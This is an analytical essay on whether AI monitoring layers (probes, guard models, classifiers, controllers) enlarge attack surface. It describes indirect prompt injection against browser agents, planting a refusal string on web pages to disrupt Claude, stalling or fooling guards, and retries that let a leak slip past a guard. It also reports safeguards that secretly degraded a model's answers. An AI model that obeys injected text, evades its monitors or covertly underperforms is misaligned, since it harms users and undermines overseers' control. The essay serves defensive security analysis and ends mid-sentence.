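# Do metacognitive monitoring layers add new attack surfaces to AI models?

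## What a monitoring layer is and what counts as a new exposure

A metacognitive monitoring layer is a part of an AI system that assesses the system's work and can change what the system does next. It may be a confidence score that determines whether a chatbot answers or abstains, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous request, or a second model that approves or vetoes each of the first model's actions. Developers add these layers to catch mistakes and misuse, and by 2026 both Google and Anthropic were running them in widely used products.

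A monitoring layer (a monitor, for short) is also another piece of software that takes in data, some of it written by strangers, and the rest of the system acts on its verdicts. It may therefore enlarge the attack surface, which is the set of resources an attacker can use to damage a system. These resources are the ways in, the ways out and the data that passes through them. Security researchers have formal measures of attack surface, and some people argue that metacognition makes AI more secure. Judging whether monitoring adds or reduces risk requires a baseline, which here is the base model, the network that does the task, without any monitoring.

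### Object level and meta level

The vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and regulates it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level about how the task is going. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing. The meta level contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse.

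Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam, who judges how well she knows an item (monitoring) and moves on once the judgment reaches the standard she has set (control). The judgment can be badly wrong. In an experiment recounted in the chapter, people told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it later recalled only 49 percent. Nelson and Narens concluded that a system may use its introspections to alter its behaviour even when they are inaccurate. For security, this means that someone who can shift the judgment can change the behaviour without touching the underlying skill.

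Monitoring can also exist without control. Nelson and Narens called this a "spylike" mechanism and gave the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, make a similar distinction for AI. They describe a chain in which a signal about the system's state feeds a control policy, which picks an action, and they count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition for language models and found that many papers use the word more loosely, applying it to a model that simply rereads and revises its output.

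The stricter sense is the useful one for studying attacks, because corrupting an assessment that nothing acts on changes only a log file. A monitor is any component that assesses the base model's inputs, internal states or outputs and whose assessment can change what the system does. The number or verdict it produces is the self-assessment signal. The "self" in self-assessment is the whole system, so the monitor can be a separate network. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) likewise includes separately trained error detectors and critique models among the ways to build metacognitive monitoring.

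### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of the answer it chose can serve as a confidence score. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Both signals come only from the model's own computation and text. Usually, a rule then withholds answers that score below a cut-off. This practice is called selective prediction.

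The quality of the signal varies widely. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 test items each and, after most answers, asked the model to keep or withdraw its answer. A model with a good signal should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by a margin of 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Accuracy was a poor predictor of signal quality. Excluding R1, the most accurate model ranked ninth at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli also cites a finding that asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20, instead of the usual 0 to 100, substantially changes how well the stated number separates right answers from wrong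 ones.

A probe looks inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design the probe multiplies each token's activations *x* by a set of learned weights *w* and averages over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

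score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The system converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. If the number is above the threshold, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing the answer. The threshold, or operating point, determines how many harmless prompts the probe flags (false positives) and how many harmful ones it misses (false negatives). Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set their threshold. The probe adds very little computation because the base model already computes the activations. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model that used more than 10,000 times as much computation for the same classification.

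A probe's capabilities depend on how engineers connect it to the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers two arrangements. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can abort a request before the next token appears. An asynchronous probe receives activations through a queue and only observes, like Nelson and Narens's spy. Engineers who use an inline probe have to decide whether the system should proceed (fail open) or stop (fail closed) when no verdict arrives in time. Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors and failing closed suitable for safety gates, where unchecked output is worse than output cut short.

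A guard model reads the text of the base model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and returns a verdict, allow or block, which the surrounding software enforces. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one. It originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this caused approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action before it runs and blocks the risky ones, and Claude then looks for another route. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* adds that the classifier reads the conversation but deliberately not the results that tools send back, and that three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, return the session to manual approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*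 (2026), Anthropic announced in August that most individual and team plans would soon start in this mode, and in October that most other Claude apps would follow.

The fourth kind of monitor is a controller, which uses a self-assessment signal to decide whether to answer, abstain, use more computation, or defer, which means handing the case to another model or a person. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) expresses the basic logic as *g*(*x*) ? *f*(*x*) : *h*(*x*), where the metacognitive function *g* examines the input *x* and decides whether the system uses the base model *f* or an alternative *h*.

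Kramár and colleagues built a controller of this sort on top of their probe, using two thresholds instead of one. The controller classifies a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and harmful if it scores above the upper one. It sends anything in between to a larger language model, which makes the final decision. When the controller deferred about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

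A controller can be useful even when its error signal is imprecise. Shakarian describes a system for solving mathematics problems that reached an accuracy of 0.877 even though fewer than half of the errors it flagged were real (a precision of 0.488). A false alarm in that system only sends the problem to a stronger model. This is a good tradeoff when false alarms are accidental, but it may be a worse one when someone can trigger them deliberately.

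### An assistant that reads web pages and acts

The AI agent in Google's Chrome browser, which carries out tasks on the web, can illustrate most of the ways an attacker might use a monitor. Parker (2025) describes the system in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A planning model reads a page's content and decides what to do next. Strangers write much of that content, including advertisements and user reviews, so some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent. This is indirect prompt injection, which Parker calls the primary new threat to browsers with AI agents. It can lead an agent to start a payment or send private data to someone else.

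Chrome's defenses include a guard model called the User Alignment Critic. After the planner proposes an action, the critic vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. The planner uses feedback from a veto to form a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the planner is the object level and the critic is the meta level. Descriptions of actions pass up to the critic, and vetoes pass down to the planner.

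Suppose a user asks such an assistant to buy a T-shirt. It opens a shop's page, reads the product description and customer reviews, and proposes adding a shirt to the cart. The guard model compares the proposal with the request and approves it. Chrome has further defences, including limits on which sites the agent may read and a confirmation step before purchases, but this simplified version is enough to show who could attack what.

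### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers' aims by the system property they target.

- **Integrity** is correct behaviour. An attacker damages it by making the assistant buy the wrong shirt, or making the guard approve an action it should veto.
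- **Availability** is timely and reliable access to the service. The assistant never finishes the purchase, or takes an hour over it.
- **Confidentiality** is the secrecy of data, whether the user's address, the examples in a model's training set or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Researchers on machine learning tend to say "privacy" for all of these.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add another aim, misuse enablement, where users get around restrictions set by the system's owner. Monitors exist in large part to enforce such restrictions, so a user who gets around a restriction has damaged the integrity of the monitored system.

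Attackers also differ in what they can access. The least demanding position is query access, which lets an attacker send requests and read the replies, as any customer can. What the attacker learns depends partly on whether the service returns probabilities along with the text. An attacker with what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control can alter material that the system will read while it runs, which can be as simple as writing a product review. Control over training data is harder to get, although strangers have some chance of it when developers collect text from the open web. Finally, an attacker who controls the model itself can change its weights.

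An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its weights and defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface reveals, and many attacks fall in between. A monitor complicates this because an attacker can know more about the monitor than about the base model, or the reverse. For example, a company might use a guard model whose weights anyone can download to monitor a secret base model.

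### The test of newness

An exposure is new if the same attacker, with the same access, could not cause the same harm to the same model with the same tools and permissions but no monitor. Holding permissions fixed matters because models often get more freedom when a monitor is added, as Claude Code did when its monitor took over approvals from people. If a company lets an assistant spend money only because a monitor is watching, a fraudulent purchase is a result of that decision, but the permission to spend made it possible, not the monitor.

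Vassilev and colleagues observe that attackers now also target protections against misuse, trying to "circumvent or disrupt" them. Under the test, often only one of these counts as a new exposure.

An attacker circumvents the guard when, for example, planted instructions in a review on the T-shirt page lead the planner to propose sending the user's home address to an unrelated site, and the guard wrongly approves. The user loses confidentiality, but the exposure is not new because the same review would do the same damage without the guard. If the guard failed because it is itself a language model, open to the same kind of misleading text as the planner, it has an inherited weakness, one that the base model already had.

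The answer can differ for disruption, as in one real case. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of its developer documentation, once published a test string that made the service refuse, as it does when its safety classifiers stop a reply partway. Programmers could use the string to check that their applications handled a refusal correctly. The blogger Aphyr reported in *Blocking Claude* that the string also worked from inside a web page, and that Claude ended conversations in which it read a page containing it. He added the string to every page of his blog to keep Claude away. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

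Someone who could only write text on a page could therefore stop the model from working for another person who asked about that page. That string has no special effect on the base model, so this loss of availability was a new exposure created by the refusal mechanism.

One objection to this verdict is that planted text can sometimes halt a base model too, by instructing it to give up. Deciding whether a harm is "the same" therefore has to include how reliably the attacker can cause it and how much of it there is. An injected instruction has to overcome any training the model has had to ignore such instructions, whereas the test string worked without persuasion. Many exposures will be new only because they make an old harm easier to cause, more reliable or larger. *From Shield to Target*, a 2026 study of agent guardrails, provides a possible example. It finds that planted text can slow a guard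 that every action must wait for, and so stall the whole agent.

Whether delaying the guard creates a new exposure also depends on how the system handles a missing verdict. If the system fails open, the T-shirt assistant keeps running unguarded, which is no worse than using the base model alone. If it fails closed, the assistant stops, and the attacker has caused an outage that would not have happened with the base model alone.

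## The case that every added monitor enlarges the attack surface

As a general rule in software security, any component that takes in outside data gives attackers something to try, and that includes security components. A stalled guard that halts a whole assistant is one example. In the early 2000s, researchers turned this rule into a measurement, which provides the clearest argument that every monitor adds risk.

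### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, wanted to know whether each new version of Windows was harder to attack than the last. He counted features that attackers often use, such as open network connections, guest accounts and services that run with administrator rights. He didn't rely on a count of known bugs because it leaves out the bugs nobody has found and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

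In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, extended Howard's list from 17 features to 20 and sorted them along three dimensions. The first is targets and enablers. Targets are the programs and data an attacker wants to control, and enablers are those the attacker uses to reach them. The second is channels, the connections that lead to these programs and data, and protocols, the rules for using those connections. The third is access rights, which determine who may do what. Adding targets or channels, or granting more generous rights, enlarges the attack surface.

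A machine's score is the sum of the weights assigned to every instance of each feature. An open network socket counts for 1.0. A named pipe, a type of connection that outsiders generally can't reach over the internet, counts for 0.8. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's security checklist, which involves disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, lowered the score to 395.4. The Code Red worm did not infect machines locked down this way.

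One item on the list, an add-in that filters particular kinds of requests to the web server, resembles a guard model. Each active filter adds 1.0 to the score, the same as an open socket, whatever the filter's purpose. In older versions of the server, these filters always ran with full system privileges, so an attacker who took over a filter could take over the machine.

### A definition and a theorem

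Howard's list depended on expert knowledge of past attacks on Windows. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced it with a definition that applies to any software. The paper describes a system as a collection of methods, pieces of code that each perform an operation. A method that receives data from outside the system is an entry point, and one that sends data outside is an exit point.

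A direct entry point gets its data straight from a user, a stored file or another system, while an indirect one gets it from another method that received it earlier. A guard that reads a web page is a direct entry point. Chrome's critic sees a description of the planned action but never the page itself, so it is an indirect entry point if the description can carry over anything from the page.

The attack surface has three parts, ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* is the set of entry and exit points. *C* is the set of channels, such as network connections. *I* is the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data such as files that an attacker can use to pass information into or out of the system. System *A* has a larger attack surface than system *B* if *A*'s surface contains everything in *B*'s and something more.

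From this definition, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing derived a theorem. If *A* has a larger surface than *B*, then, everything else being equal,

attacks(*A*) ⊃ attacks(*B*)

This means that every potential attack on *B* is also a potential attack on *A*, and that *A* has at least one more. A potential attack is any sequence of operations in which data passes into or out of the system. *A* has all of *B*'s methods, so every sequence that can occur in *B* can also occur in *A*. *A*'s extra method allows at least one sequence that cannot occur in *B*. A developer who adds components to a new version of a program therefore adds potential attacks, and Manadhata and colleagues advise that developers who do this should do it knowingly.

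Guard models seem to fit the theorem well. A guard adds code, inputs and outputs to an existing system. By this argument, a guarded model has more potential attacks than the same model without a guard, however well written the guard is. But the argument assumes everything else stays equal, which may not be true when the added component blocks inputs or outputs.

### Weighing damage against effort

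A bare count treats a harmless method and a dangerous one alike. To correct this, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing give each resource a ratio:

*r* = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

Damage potential is how much harm an attacker can do with the resource. For a method, it depends on the privileges with which the method runs. Effort is the work an attacker must do to get the access rights needed to use it. The attack surface measurement is a set of three sums, one for each kind of resource:

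(Σ *r*(*m*) over methods *m* in *M*, Σ *r*(*c*) over channels *c* in *C*, Σ *r*(*d*) over data items *d* in *I*)

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives a full worked comparison of ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs for transferring files to and from a server.

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 312.99 | 392.33 |
| Channels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
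| Data items | 18.90 | 17.60 |

Wu-FTPD's higher score for methods comes largely from one group. It has 39 entry and exit points that run as root, the most powerful account on the machine, and that anyone can reach without logging in. Root privilege has a damage potential of 5 and access without a login has an effort of 1, so each of these contributes 5 and together they contribute 195, about half the total. ProFTPD has 27 of them. (The published counts and weights for ProFTPD's methods actually add up to 322.00 instead of 312.99, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

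Neither program is better overall. ProFTPD suits an administrator who worries most about someone seizing control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD suits one who worries most about the safety of stored files.

The weights are also a matter of judgment. Manadhata and colleagues found that with much larger gaps between the privilege levels, ProFTPD could score worse on methods, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. They checked the general approach by surveying 20 experienced system administrators, 70 percent of whom agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. They also studied 110 Microsoft security bulletins and found that flaws in more privileged methods had higher severity ratings, while flaws that required more access had lower ones. They did not check the final scores against real attacks.

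Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, later applied the measure to three successive versions of a component made by the business software company SAP. New features raised the score from 4,649 to 4,687 and then to about 5,298. The last increase would have been larger if SAP's developers had not also converted one public interface into an internal one, which only other parts of the platform can use. A method that adds 73 to the score in a public interface adds only about 4 in an internal one. By the same logic, a guard that only the planner can call adds much less to the attack surface than a guard that any customer can query.

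### The shopping assistant with and without a guard

The weights for file servers don't apply to language models, but the inventory of resources does. The table below lists what a guard adds to the T-shirt assistant, with the closest equivalent in the base model and one harm an attacker could cause through each addition. The last column shows whether each harm passes the test of newness.

| What the guard adds | Closest equivalent in the base model | Possible harm | New or inherited |
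|---|---|---|---|
| A second reading of the shop's text | The planner reads it | The guard approves a bad purchase | Inherited |
| A policy prompt | The planner's instructions | An altered policy vetoes every purchase | New, unless the attacker can also alter the planner's instructions |
| Training data | The planner's training data | The guard learns to veto one shop's products | New, unless the planner learns from the same data |
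| Threshold settings | None | A lower threshold blocks harmless purchases | New, unless the attacker can also switch off the planner |
| A software supply chain | The planner's own software | A malicious update runs on the company's machines | New |
| Verdicts | None | Someone learns private information from what the guard blocks | New |
| Delays | The planner's response time | A slowed guard holds up the purchase | New if it is easier or worse than slowing the planner |
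| Logs | Any records the assistant already keeps | A thief reads customers' requests | New if nobody kept these records before |
| The power to block | The planner can give up | Text on the page triggers a veto | New if it is more reliable than persuading the planner to give up |

Attackers can exploit several of these resources in two opposite ways, only one of which is a new attack. Rewriting the guard's policy prompt to approve everything leaves the user no worse off than having no guard, but rewriting it to veto everything stops purchases. The same two attacks work on the training data and the threshold. The argument that monitors enlarge the attack surface is therefore weaker for bad actions that the guard fails to catch and stronger for outages, leaks and compromised software.

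Counting the rows in the table would exaggerate the danger, because some of the attacks take far more effort than others. Anyone can write a product review, so the only exposure in the table that is clearly inherited is also one of the easiest to exploit. Changing a threshold usually requires access to the company's own systems, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to disable the assistant.

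The measure undercounts in another respect. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues note that it covers only attacks in which data passes into or out of the system, and they exclude side channels. The score would not include an attacker who learns something from a guard's response time.

### Flaws in real guardrail software

An attack of the kind in the supply chain row has already happened. Guardrails AI is an open-source toolkit that developers use to check the inputs and outputs of language models. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker published a malicious version of it on May 11, 2026, on the public site from which programmers install Python packages. Security researchers spotted the release within about two hours, and the site quarantined the project. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source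 flaws, reports that the malicious version was part of a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages.

The project's advisory, *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (OSV, 2026), has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It told anyone who had installed the release to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every password and key accessible from it. The maintainers found no evidence that the attacker had taken user data through the project's own systems.

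This was a new exposure, because the malicious release could only harm people who installed the toolkit. But the worm spread through whatever packages it could reach, regardless of their purpose, so the cause had little to do with monitoring. The incident supports the general claim that adding software, including monitors, adds risk.

A second incident involved LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes an application's requests to models from different companies. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a release in October contained malware that stole cloud logins, developer secrets and AI keys. LiteLLM offers guardrails, but companies can use the gateway without them. The incident is not evidence about monitors, because a company that already used LiteLLM to reach its base model would have faced the same malware without one.

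Flaws in LiteLLM's guardrail feature itself are better evidence. The gateway lets administrators write their own guardrails as small programs. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) describes a flaw in this feature that let an attacker run any code inside the gateway. The gateway runs with root privileges in the standard Docker image (a ready-made package for installing the program). In the default configuration, the attacker first needed an administrator's credential. The developers have fixed the flaw.

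The LiteLLM flaw illustrates the ratio of damage to effort. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues also scored two mail servers, giving root privilege a damage potential of 5 and administrator access an effort of 4. With those weights, the flaw would contribute 5/4, or 1.25, to the attack surface. If anyone could have used it without logging in, it would have contributed 5.

Experts can disagree sharply about such weights. NVD's *CVE-2026-59821 Detail* records another flaw in the same feature, also fixed, that could let a privileged user's guardrail code expose the gateway's secrets. LiteLLM's advisory scored the flaw 2.1 out of 10, or "low". *CVE-2026-59821*, from the software company Red Hat, scored it 7.2, or "important", on an older version of the same scale, because a successful attacker could fully compromise the gateway. Both scores assume an attacker who already has high privileges, so much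 of the disagreement is about how bad the result would be.

### Does a larger surface predict trouble?

A few advisories show that monitoring software can have serious flaws, but not that exposed code generally has more of them. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues looked for this pattern in Windows 8 in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*. Earlier methods for mapping an attack surface took a lot of manual work, so the team used crash reports to approximate it. When a program crashes, the computer can save a stack trace, a list of the pieces of code that were active at the time. If a user's activity led to the crash, the user's input may have reached that code. After removing crashes due to faulty hardware, the team counted every binary (a compiled program file) in the remaining traces as part of the attack surface.

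The resulting surface included 48.4 percent of the Windows binaries and 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities. Binaries on the surface had, on average, about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as those off it. Crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, pointed to just 7.1 percent of the binaries, but these contained 40.6 percent of the vulnerabilities.

This is a strong correlation, but it has several possible explanations. Code that crashes has bugs, so the crash reports may have included badly written code as well as exposed code. People also look for vulnerabilities in code they can reach, so flaws in hidden code may remain unknown. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known vulnerabilities may bias the result. They studied only one system and had no complete map of its attack surface to compare with their approximation.

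Being on the attack surface is also weak evidence of whether a particular component is unsafe. Theisen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which binaries had vulnerabilities. When they limited it to the exposed half of Windows, the share of vulnerable binaries that it found rose only from 7 percent to 10 percent.

The larger problem with applying the study to monitors is that it compares parts of one finished system. Its results suggest where a reviewer should look for flaws, but they can't show how adding a part changes the security of the whole system, especially when that part exists to stop attacks on the others. A monitor could contain more flaws than any other component and still prevent more harm than it causes.

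The Sasser worm is cleaner evidence that exposure matters, because the flaw stayed the same while the exposure varied. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues recount that the worm exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. This is a good reason to limit who can reach a guard, but it doesn't show that a system is better off without one.

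### Credit for the attacks a guard stops

The main objection to the surface argument is that it includes what a component exposes but leaves out what it prevents. A virus scanner enlarges the attack surface, but people install one because they expect it to stop more attacks than it allows. Howard, Pincus and Wing recognized this benefit, and their ways of reducing the attack surface include "deploying one or more security technologies" to reduce the number of possible attacks, as well as removing features.

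The theorem avoids the issue by assuming that everything else is equal. Its proof requires that whatever could happen in the smaller system can still happen in the larger one. This is reasonable for a new file format or an extra login page. A working guard violates the assumption, because its purpose is to make some sequences of events impossible. If the guard vetoes a proposal that planted text has caused, then an attack on the base model no longer works on the guarded one. The correct comparison is

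attacks(guarded) = attacks(base) − blocked + added

where "blocked" is the set of attacks that the guard reliably prevents and "added" is the set that the guard makes possible. The theorem covers only the case in which the guard blocks nothing.

The weighted measure has the same gap. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing compare it to the standard formula for risk, which would multiply each resource's ratio *r* by *p*, the probability that the resource has an exploitable flaw. Because such flaws are hard to predict, they set *p* to 1 for every resource. This is a cautious choice for comparing two file servers, but it leaves out the benefit of a guard, which is meant to make attacks through the planner less likely to succeed.

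Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner's reading of web pages has a ratio of 10 and the guard adds resources whose ratios total 2. The surface measurement then rises by a fifth, from 10 to 12. Suppose also that attacks through web pages succeed 30 percent of the time without the guard and 3 percent with it, and that attacks on the guard itself succeed 20 percent of the time. Multiplying each ratio by its success rate gives a risk of 10 × 0.3 = 3 without the guard and 10 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 with it, a fall of more than three quarters.

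Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing give an example in which the measure conflicts with common sense. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first seems safer. They reply that similar systems should rarely differ this much. But an AI agent may well have one entry point that matters far more than the rest. An attacker can exploit the agent's reading of web pages with almost no effort, and through it reach a component that can spend the user's money. Making that route much harder to use could justify adding several minor ones.

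A supporter of the surface argument can answer that the guard's benefit is less certain than its added surface. The guard's code, settings and power to block exist from the day a company installs it, whereas the 3 percent in the example is a guess about attackers who have not yet adapted to the guard. The real figure could be 25 percent, which would make the risk 2.9 and leave the guard with almost no effect. The estimate also depends on whether the same text can fool both the planner and the guard. To know whether a guard is worth its added surface, a developer has to measure how often it stops attackers who know it is there.

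## The case that a monitor adds protection and no new route to harm

Defenders of monitoring can deny that a monitor adds any attacks to weigh against the ones it stops. They can argue that if a monitor can only stop things, its worst failure leaves users where they would have been without it. They can also argue that the base model already had any weaknesses the monitor has.

### A monitor that can only say no

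For an input *x*, let *B*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the base model might release and *V*(*x*) the set that the monitor would veto. With the monitor in place, the system can release only

*G*(*x*) = (*B*(*x*) − *V*(*x*)) ∪ {*r*}

where *r* is a fixed refusal message. Let *H*(*x*) be the set of outputs that would be harmful in reply to *x*. If the refusal is harmless, then

*G*(*x*) ∩ *H*(*x*) ⊆ *B*(*x*) ∩ *H*(*x*)

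The base model could already have released every harmful output that the monitored system can release, because the monitor only removes outputs.

Suppose the T-shirt assistant's planner reads the shop's page and might then propose adding the right shirt to the cart, adding the wrong shirt, or sending the user's address to an unrelated site. A good guard vetoes the last two, while a useless guard approves all three, which leaves the same possibilities as having no guard. An attacker who fully controlled the guard's verdicts could choose which of the three proposals to let through but could not add a fourth.

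This veto argument doesn't depend on the monitor being accurate, and would apply even to one that decided at random. That makes it much stronger than a claim that monitors usually work.

*Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (Huang and Nonato de Paula, 2025) describes a defence that in theory has this form. The model drafts several answers and rates how harmful each one is. If all of them pass, the system releases the least harmful one. Otherwise, it releases a fixed refusal.

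The argument needs a small amendment for monitors that act while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier at Anthropic that scores a reply after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. The user then sees only the beginning of a reply that the base model would have finished. Every word comes from the base model, but an answer about a medicine could stop just before its warning about the dose.

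### Five assumptions behind the argument

The veto argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The base model stays the same when developers add the monitor.
2. The monitor can only block.
3. Blocking is not itself a harm.
4. Nobody relaxes other safeguards because the monitor exists.
5. The verdict reveals nothing useful to an attacker.

None of these is true by definition, so evidence about real systems has to decide each one.

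Some monitors do change the base model. In the framework that Wei and colleagues propose, the function *g* can choose between models, but it can also feed its findings into the model's reasoning, written *f*(*x*; *g*(*θ*)), where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, or lead to an adapted model, *f*′. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a similar idea for future research, building classifier signals into how models generate responses. A model altered in this way may write things that the original never would have, so *B*(*x*) no longer limits what the system can release.

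Monitors in use also do more than block requests. When a safety classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the system redirects it to Claude Opus 4.8 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The possible outputs then include anything Opus 4.8 might write in reply. The veto argument holds only if Opus 4.8 is at least as safe as Fable 5 on the redirected requests.

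At its release, Fable 5 also had "invisible" safeguards that reduced its capabilities for people working on frontier language models. Critics called this "secret sabotage" and Anthropic apologized, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Safeguards that deliberately worsen answers may produce ones that the unmonitored model would never have given.

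Even a plain veto can make harm more likely if the system tries again afterwards, as Chrome's planner does. Suppose the planner proposes leaking the user's address 1 percent of the time, and an attacker makes the guard veto everything else. With unlimited retries, the planner will almost certainly propose the leak eventually, and the guard will approve it. The set of possible outputs hasn't changed, but the leak has become much more likely. Limiting retries mostly fixes this, since the chance of a leak in three independent attempts is about 3 percent.

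Blocking can itself cause harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Someone who can trigger such blocks deliberately can deny other people the service, as the test string on Aphyr's blog did. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through a task, it could also leave files or payments in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

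Companies often add a monitor so that they can relax other restrictions, as with Claude Code's approvals. Sharma and colleagues wrote that they aimed to enable wide deployment of models with advanced scientific capabilities. When the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier for the behaviour that had prompted the controls. Harms that follow from wider access don't count against the monitor under the test of newness, but the person harmed would have been safer if the company had used the monitor and kept the old restrictions.

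A monitor's verdicts can leak information to attackers when users can see them. Poireault reports that Fable 5, for example, notifies users when it redirects a request. Each allow-or-block verdict carries at most one bit, but an attacker can send thousands of requests. A monitor that cuts off a reply partway can reveal more at once. A 1,000-token reply could stop at any token or not at all, and those 1,001 possible outcomes amount to about ten bits. Hiding the monitor's decisions from users would reduce the leak, but Anthropic got into trouble for doing that with its invisible safeguards.

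The veto argument is valid but covers fewer systems than it seems to. It works best for a separate guard that returns only "allow" or "block", on a system whose permissions stay fixed. For such a guard, it rules out new harmful outputs but not outages or leaks.

### Weaknesses the model already had

According to the inheritance argument, an attack that fools a monitor exploits a weakness the base model already had. Text can mislead a probe only by changing the base model's internal activations. A guard model is usually another language model trained on similar text by similar methods, so the same tricks may work on both. When a model grades its own answers, the monitor and the base model are the same network.

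Proponents can fairly ask that critics who fool a guard also try the same attack on the base model.

No researcher seems to have defended the argument in this form. Huang and Nonato de Paula come closest. They use the model's own reasoning instead of an additional classifier, because they consider such a classifier "vulnerable to dynamic attacks" that force developers to retrain it. This suggests that a system without new components avoids new weaknesses, but they don't argue that a weakness is harmless because the base model shares it.

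It would be hard to argue that a monitor adds no new route to harm, because the same weakness can have different consequences in different places. Suppose planted text can convince a language model that an ordinary recipe is dangerous. A base model might produce one silly warning, but a guard that suspends accounts would lock people out. The guard inherits this flaw from the base model, but the attacker also needs the guard's power to suspend accounts, which the base model lacks. An argument based on inherited flaws also doesn't cover the monitor's own software, settings and training data.

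Defending monitors on the grounds that they share the base model's weaknesses has a further problem, because the more weaknesses a monitor shares with the model, the fewer attacks it can stop. Anthropic makes nearly the opposite claim about its probes, saying that an attacker can trick Claude's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal representations. If that is right, probes are useful because they don't inherit all of the model's weaknesses. How often monitors and models fail together is an empirical question.

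### Metacognition as a design principle

In *Position*, a paper accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent case for building self-monitoring into AI. They argue that metacognition should be a general design principle for making AI more accurate, secure and efficient. For security, they expect a system that monitors itself to notice unusual inputs, reject suspicious ones and recover when conditions change.

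Their formal argument is mainly about efficiency. The base model *f* can run in different modes *c*, such as a cheap model or an expensive one. A controller *π* picks the mode for each input *x*ᵢ, taking into account the input and the state of the system. The designer then chooses *f* and *π* to minimize

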